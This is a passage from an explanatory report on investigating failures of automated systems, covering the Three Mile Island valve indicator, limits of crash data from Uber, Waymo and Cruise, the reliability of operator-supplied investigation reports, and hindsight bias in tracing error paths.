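In the Three Mile Island accident, which involved no AI, the control panel showed the command to close a relief valve instead of the valve's position. If the service item is the relief valve's position, the panel's indication was a value error, and the operators could not detect it from that display because the reading was what they expected. An architecture model could have shown that the panel was connected to the command but not to a sensor on the valve. Predicting how the operators would respond to the false indication required knowledge of their training and procedures. Hugues and Cancila report that maintenance had also left another valve closed when it should have been open, which indirectly contributed to the reactor overheating.

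### Harm, missing data and hindsight

Investigators mostly study events that caused serious harm. The NTSB declined to investigate an Amazon drone that clipped an internet cable in Texas because the event did not meet its threshold, FLYING reports. Investigators are even less likely to examine errors that a tracker or a safety monitor stops. Like fault injection, accident reports can therefore show that an error can lead to harm by a particular path, but not how often this happens.

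Wider crash statistics suggest that the few severe cases are not typical. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined federal reports on highly automated vehicles in the United States and judged that only 22% of the crash involvements were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. These figures do not identify the internal errors behind the crashes.

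Investigators also depend on the operator for much of the data. In Tempe, Uber supplied the recordings of what its software had detected. The NTSB could check the car's movements against data from Volvo's separate modules, but those modules held no record of how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Exponent relied on information from Cruise for its report and stated that it could not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

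One of Exponent's conclusions supports that caution, because it is hard to reconcile with the company's own calculation. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent stated in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened 2.9 seconds before impact.

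For most crashes, the public record contains much less detail. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from July 2026. A car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo taxi. The start resembles the Cruise collision, but Waymo wrote the account, and readers cannot reconstruct a chain of typed errors from it because it does not describe what the taxi's sensors detected or how its software classified the cyclist.

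Even with good data, the choice of the first error depends on the investigator's purpose, and each choice suggests a different remedy. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, whereas an engineer tracing data through the software would start with the misclassification. In San Francisco, Exponent traced the dragging to the taxi's incorrect classification of the collision as a side impact, while Koopman also criticised the taxi's earlier acceleration as the pedestrian crossed its lane.

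Hindsight also makes an error's path look more obvious than it was. An analyst who knows the outcome can easily draw the few connections that led to it and leave out the many others that looked equally dangerous. A stricter test would check whether an error model that engineers completed before the accident already contained the path.
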